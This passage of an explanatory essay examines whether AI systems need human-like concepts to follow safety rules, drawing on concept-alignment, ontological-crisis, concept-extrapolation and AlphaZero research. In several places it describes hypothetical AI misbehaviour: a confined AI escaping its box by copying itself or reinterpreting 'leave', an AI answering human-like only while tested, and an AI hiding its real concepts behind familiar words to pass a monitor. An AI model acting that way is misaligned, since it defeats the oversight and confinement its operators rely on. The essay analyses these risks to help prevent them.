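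Experts can differ even more deeply. Rane and colleagues (2024) give the example of a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton discussing "motion". The Aristotelian uses the word to include changes of quality, such as a leaf turning brown, while the Newtonian is thinking of the movement of objects like cannonballs. An average of the two concepts would be useless to both people.

One proposed answer is to aim for the degree of understanding that people have with one another. Researchers would measure how well people share a concept, and an AI would have to do at least as well. People also correct misunderstandings as they talk. For example, someone from a region without apples may not know what an apple is, but can say so. The AI would have to be able to correct misunderstandings too.

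This works for apples, but less well for concepts that people dispute. Two groups may disagree about whether an embryo is a person or whether a tax is theft, and measurement cannot determine which group an AI should follow. That decision belongs to whoever has the authority to give the instruction, such as a patient, a court or a legislature. The AI needs to represent the concept as disputed and identify which version applies. An AI that could represent several versions separately would do this better than one that represented only their average.

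Human concepts also carry human prejudices. If people associate nursing with women, an AI that learns their similarity judgments may make the same association, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that it could exaggerate the bias. But less human-like concepts are not necessarily fairer. Rane and colleagues mention an AI system that labelled Black people as primates. Hardly anyone who looked at the pictures would have accepted that label, so a better match with human judgment would have prevented the harm.

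Understanding a stereotype is different from using it. An AI that checks job advertisements for discrimination has to know which words people associate with men, but an AI that selects candidates should not let those associations affect its choices. A general score for similarity to people would count the associations as correct in both cases, so any requirement that an AI resemble people would need to list the ways it should not.

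### Looking safe and scoring well

People can share a mistaken idea of what is safe. *Similarity Field Theory* (Ng, 2025) argues that AI systems learn about safety from human descriptions and judgments, which may not capture everything that makes something safe. For example, builders used asbestos for decades because it protected people from fire. An AI that had perfectly learned their concept of a safe material would have recommended it.

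People can be wrong about the facts that determine whether something harms them, so the problem remains even if we don't accept Ng's idea of an underlying safety concept separate from any observer. The best reply is that the builders had the right concept of harm but were wrong about asbestos, and would have called it harmful if they had known about the lung disease. An AI should therefore match the judgments people would make with better information, and should tell them when it has that information. This is harder to test than matching their present judgments, because nobody can ask people what they would say if they knew something they don't. Researchers could at least take cases where opinion has already changed, give an AI only the older opinions and the later evidence, and check whether it reaches the later judgment.

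A score may also stop being useful once developers train for it. Networks that relied on a single planted pixel got high similarity scores, and so did random noise after enough adjustment. A developer who must reach a certain score before selling a product has a reason to choose the easiest test and the measure that gives the highest score, even without meaning to cheat. A capable AI might recognise the test and give human-like answers only while being tested.

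Evaluators can make it harder for an AI to pass tests of human-like concepts without having those concepts by keeping test cases secret, replacing them often, and using several measures with different weaknesses. They can also examine the AI's internal states, since an AI can probably choose its answers more easily than it can reorganise its representations. This advantage shrinks if developers train directly on the internal measure, so they should keep at least one test out of training and out of choosing between model versions. Evaluators should then compare that test's results with what the AI does in actual use.

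### What would a usable requirement specify?

A requirement that an AI have "human-like concepts" is too vague to enforce. It would first have to name the concepts, which depend on the AI's job. For the AI in the lead box, they include "leave", "copy", "influence" and "outside". For a medical assistant, they include "consent", "harm" and "emergency". We learn little about any of these from a good score on animals and furniture. A program that predicts how proteins fold may need no human-like concepts for its main task, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite this as a case where human ways of representing things could hinder the program. The requirement should also specify whose version of each concept applies.

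The test should concentrate on the boundary of each concept, because an average over many pairs of items can hide a serious mistake about one of them. For "leave", evaluators could write cases that range from obvious escapes to unusual ones, such as copying the program to another room, sending instructions to a person outside, or training a second AI to do the same work. They would check both how the AI classifies each case and what it does when it has a reason to leave, because an AI that correctly classifies copying itself as leaving is still unsafe if it copies itself anyway.

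The threshold should take account of how far people agree. If $s$ is the AI's score, $g$ the score for guessing and $h$ the human ceiling, a simple scale is

$$\frac{s - g}{h - g}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 at the ceiling. AligNet's teacher, with 61.7% on a test where guessing gets 33.3% and the ceiling is 66.7%, would score 0.85. That may be good enough for sorting photographs. For the lead box, even 1 may not be enough, because a low ceiling means that people themselves disagree about many of the cases. Where nearly everyone agrees, the requirement could set a maximum error rate. To be 95% confident that an AI makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 such cases, evaluators would need about 3,000 independent cases without a single mistake. Where people are divided, the AI should recognise this and ask before it acts.

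Finally, the requirement has to say under what changes in conditions the result must hold. Ng derives a limit on how far agreement on a tested case extends to an untested one. Suppose two observers score how well each case fits a concept, and $r$ is the smaller score for the tested case divided by the larger. In the simplest version, if both observers give the two cases a similarity of at least $s$ in either direction, their agreement on the untested case is at least

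$$r\,s^2$$

With $r = 0.9$, the guaranteed agreement is 0.58 when $s = 0.8$ and 0.23 when $s = 0.5$. The real agreement could be much higher, but the guarantee weakens quickly as cases become less familiar. It weakens further if the observers' similarity judgments are less consistent with each other than the formula assumes.

Evaluators would therefore need to test the AI under the new conditions they expect it to meet: other languages, new tools, longer tasks, users who try to mislead it, and situations in which breaking the rule would help it finish its work. They would also need to repeat the tests after further training, since training a model on one value can change how it acts on others. If an AI passed when it could only answer questions, evaluators would need to retest its concept of "leave" before anyone gave it the ability to copy files.

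## What happens when an AI learns concepts that people lack?

Passing a test of human-like concepts may not be enough if an AI later acquires concepts that nobody had when they wrote the rules. Sotala illustrates this problem of alien concepts with Flatland, a two-dimensional world. Someone there has drawn a rectangle and forbidden everybody to enter it. Then the Flatlanders discover height. The rectangle's walls might go up forever or stop at some height, with or without a roof. The drawing doesn't show which, because whoever made it didn't know about height.

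If $F$ is the forbidden region on the ground and $F'$ the forbidden region in three dimensions, the old rule only requires that

$$(x, y, 0) \in F' \iff (x, y) \in F$$

An endless column, a box two metres high and a flat patch you can fly over all meet this condition. In Gärdenfors's terms, the Flatlanders have gained a quality dimension, and an AI could gain one from a new sensor or a new way of thinking. The lead box has the same weakness, because "Stay within this box" relies on an everyday idea of location. An AI that understood quantum mechanics might find a way out that didn't count as leaving under its new concepts.

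Something similar happened when people invented the aeroplane. Nobody had needed to define how far up a landowner's property went, and now landowners could try to forbid flights over their fields. Courts and legislatures eventually limited their rights to a certain height. But as one of Sotala's readers pointed out, countries still expect foreign aircraft to have permission to fly over them. So the idea of a right to land now covers a different amount of airspace for a farmer than for a state.

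### Redrawing a concept by what it was for

Sotala sees concepts as tools for getting rewards, so he proposes that when a new dimension appears, we should redraw the old concept in whatever way best serves what we already value. He guesses that people used this approach to decide whether planes could fly over private land. A plane high overhead does the landowner no harm, flying would be almost impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below, and before radar a ban would have been very hard to enforce. In Flatland, if the rectangle is forbidden because monsters live in it, the Flatlanders should find out how high the monsters can reach.

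People don't always agree on the result. Sotala expects that some landowners cared more about complete control of their land than about other people's convenience, and would have drawn the line elsewhere.

Sotala models the AI on a physicist who learns that location is not a basic concept in quantum mechanics. The physicist doesn't conclude that jumping out of a sixth-floor window is now safe, because a new theory won't change what the fall feels like. Similarly, Sotala wants the AI's reward to stay defined over its old, classical picture of the world. Redefining "location" would not change that picture, so the AI would gain nothing by it. He called these ideas very preliminary and probably wrong.

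One commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the first reward function using a crude picture of the world, and that function has to remain right when the AI becomes far more capable. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. It is especially hard in the lead box example. The Flatlanders can consult the reason for their rule, which is the monsters, but an AI rewarded only for staying in the box has no further reason to consult, so its reward has the same gap as the rule.

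Sotala proposed giving the AI a kind of childhood, in which people would slowly increase its power while telling it which actions were good and bad. He acknowledged that this might be impossible if AI developed very quickly, and that the AI would pick up its teachers' particular values.

The same commenter also argued that an AI uses the same concepts for what it observes and what it imagines, so if the reward depends only on which concepts are active, the AI could earn it by imagining a good outcome. The reward must therefore depend only on what the AI believes has really happened. DeepMind's Atari player didn't face this problem because the game supplied all of its experience. Sotala replied that he hadn't really thought about how to connect an AI's learned values to the world.

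Another reader suggested wording the rule so that it depends less on physics. If people point to a marked area and explain that they need to know where the AI is, the AI can check whether a new interpretation of the marking would still let them know where it is. This seems better than giving the AI a boundary without a reason, but it also gives the AI more freedom to interpret its orders, which it could do badly.

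### Carrying a goal over to a new model

Four years before Sotala's posts, de Blanc (2011) tried to solve a version of the problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its goal no longer makes sense. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use that definition to determine what to aim for.

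One way out is to define the goal by the agent's own sensations, which are the same under any model. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and the agent might tamper with its sensations instead. He proposes translating the goal. If $U(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ in the old model, and $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is how far the new state $s$ corresponds to it, then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

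A computer searches for the correspondence $\phi$ and a second one in the opposite direction that together best let each model stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's prediction.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The program matched each end with the same end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a value of 1 and the other places get 0, as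 we would hope. If the goal had been the third of the four places, the same matching would give 1 to the fourth of the five and about 0.5 to the middle, so the agent would still aim to stand one step from the right-hand end.

Even in this tiny world, the search found several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten attempts. The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a Flatlander who begins to see height. More fundamentally, the correspondence depends only on how the two models behave, not on why anyone wanted the goal, and that reason decided the question of aeroplanes.

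### When several extensions fit the old data

Stuart Armstrong, one of the three researchers who proposed the lead box, explains his approach, concept extrapolation, in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In his main example, an AI gets a reward for pictures of happy people. Every smiling face in the training pictures has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling one has "sad". Later the AI learns to change the writing, so it can produce miserable faces labelled "happy". Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a test in which a system has to notice that the expression and the word no longer match and propose several possible interpretations of its reward.

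With two yes-or-no features there are four kinds of picture, and the training data settle only two of them. Four rules fit these data perfectly: go by the face, go by the writing, require both, or accept either. With $k$ features that always occurred together, the number of rules is

$$2^{\,2^k - 2}$$

This is 4 for two features and 64 for three. Real pictures have far more, so the AI needs some way to choose.

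Unlabelled data can show which features are worth separating. Armstrong gives the example of pictures with a zero above a zero, or a one above a one. An AI could tell the two kinds apart by any curve in either digit. But if it later sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, or the reverse, the useful question is whether to classify them by the top digit or the bottom one.

The AI can then ask a person about a case where the remaining rules give different answers. If the person says that a smiling face labelled "sad" is happy, two of the four rules are left, and a second question narrows them to one. This works well for faces, but a Flatlander who has never heard of height couldn't answer the equivalent question about the rectangle.

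Armstrong also hopes that simplicity will help. If people train an AI on videos of happy people, the rule that fits best is to produce more such videos, and the AI might fill the universe with them. He says he strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that real human happiness is one of the next simplest explanations, well ahead of, say, the movements of Jupiter's moons. If so, ruling out the first explanation might be enough to point the AI towards real happiness.

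Another option is to keep several candidates and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i \log v_i(a)$$

Suppose one plan scores 100 if the writing matters and 1 if the faces matter, while another scores 40 either way. Adding the scores favours the first plan, by 101 to 80. Adding their logarithms favours the second, by 7.4 to 4.6, because a very low score under one candidate counts more heavily.

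Filan objected that some candidates are exact opposites. Everything he has done so far fits both the rule that he wants a high bank balance and the rule that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Beyond that length, no compromise would satisfy both rules. Armstrong replied that combining candidates was only a placeholder for a full method, and that an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour hinted at it.

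This reply is sensible, but the AI still has to know which changes are relevant. A longer blockchain makes no difference to most human values, while removing everyone's consciousness would make an enormous difference. Armstrong granted that people use their own judgment to tell such changes apart. An AI would therefore need some fairly human concepts to extend the others correctly.

Sometimes a concept has no single correct extension. The old concept of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase did not intend. We approve of that extension, but we judge it by values that it helped to form.

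### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People could also learn the new concepts themselves. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim (2023) pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, $H$ and $M$. She is most interested in $M - H$, what only machines know. She compares it to the Korean concept of jeong, an affection between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. Foreigners can learn it, but they have to learn a good deal about Korean culture first. She says $M - H$ includes a famous move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and she expects many unforeseen harms from AI to come from there too.

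In Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Kim and others tested whether people could learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing against itself and never saw a human game. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in its internal space that was more active along the continuation it chose than along those it rejected:

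$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state at step $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the state at the same step of a rejected one. Keeping the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$ small makes the concept simpler. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

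They then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't have them yet, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they removed the 27.1% that weren't easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

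| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of players who practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the AI students, which learned a concept better from examples of it than from random positions.

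In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king. In one continuation, this let it give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and gain a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four. Provoking a pawn advance and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas in chess. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which ideas it considers relevant to a position. If they are right, the grandmasters were learning new uses for concepts they already had, which is probably much easier than learning a new dimension. The grandmasters were also some of the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable.

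### Inventing words for new concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without any names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words that both can use. A long description in ordinary words might explain any concept, but it would be awkward to repeat and hard to combine with other ideas. A single word is easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". Using a new word for a model's version of "sentiment", for example, would also remind researchers that it may differ from theirs.

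Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used. The training examples are pairs of answers, one that fits the concept and one that doesn't. In one test, the researchers asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find the right number only about 20% of the time, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

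The researchers also tried to learn a concept from Gemma. They had it score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an extremely "not good" recipe, it refused to give one. The average scores were close, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but the result suggests that Gemma gives its own refusals low scores.

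In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can explain such words. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and used its description in place of the word. The descriptions moved Gemma 83% of the way on average. For frequent use of the word "like", however, the description moved it only 32% of the way, compared with 103% for the new word.

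When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". This makes little sense to a person, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

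The researchers had chosen all seven concepts, so they could see that "lack" was an odd name for brevity. They could not judge a name this way if only the model had the concept. They could still check whether a description produces the right behaviour, but "lack" partly passes that test even though a person learns nothing useful from it.

### How far can people follow?

A recent example of AI work that people can't follow is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares it to AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports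 that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, but that no person has read it all. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Even so, the proof may not contain concepts that people lack. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. These figures are rough because the sorting relied partly on file names, but they suggest that the difficulty comes from combining familiar ideas on a scale that no person could manage.

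A proof's length alone is poor evidence that it is strange. When Thomas Hales and his colleagues had a computer check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, a few hundred pages of argument became about half a million lines of code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge also expects most of his proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

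If the obstacle is length, a shorter argument will help more than new words. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to give more credit for digesting proofs, so that a result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people can't share and understand is not a proof at all. That seems too strict, since the computer check gives us excellent reason to believe the theorem. But they are right that mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true, which the check doesn't explain.

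### Should an AI keep to human concepts?

Developers could try to avoid the problem by allowing an AI to use only human concepts, but it is unclear how much capability the AI would lose. Schut and colleagues didn't remove the new concepts from AlphaZero and measure how much worse it played. However, they suggest that people choose simpler, safer moves partly because they get tired, run short of time and can calculate less than AlphaZero. A program without these limits would give up good moves for no benefit if it had to think the same way.

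A restriction might also fail without anyone noticing. If developers reward an AI for explaining itself in human terms, it could keep its own concepts and learn to translate them into familiar words. A monitor that read only those words would not detect that the AI meant something different by them. "Lack" is a harmless example of a familiar word with a meaning that people wouldn't guess.

Teaching people has limits too. After Kim's talk, an audience member asked why she didn't restrict $M$ instead of expanding $H$. She answered a slightly different question, explaining that people can't learn all of $M$ because it is too big and some of it may be beyond human intelligence. So people will have to choose which machine concepts to learn, and those that could change the meaning of a safety rule seem like a good place to start.

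For many tasks, it may be enough for people to understand the result. Mathematicians understand the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean can check the steps of a proof, so strange concepts in the proof would not make the theorem any less certain. An AI could also design a drug using concepts that nobody shares, and doctors could still test whether patients recover.

The lead box has no equivalent of Lean. Its owners can check only the ways of leaving that they have thought of, and the dangerous one may involve a dimension they don't know about. An AI that discovers such a dimension should therefore treat the rule as unclear and ask before acting on any interpretation. The owners would then need to understand the new concept well enough to answer sensibly.
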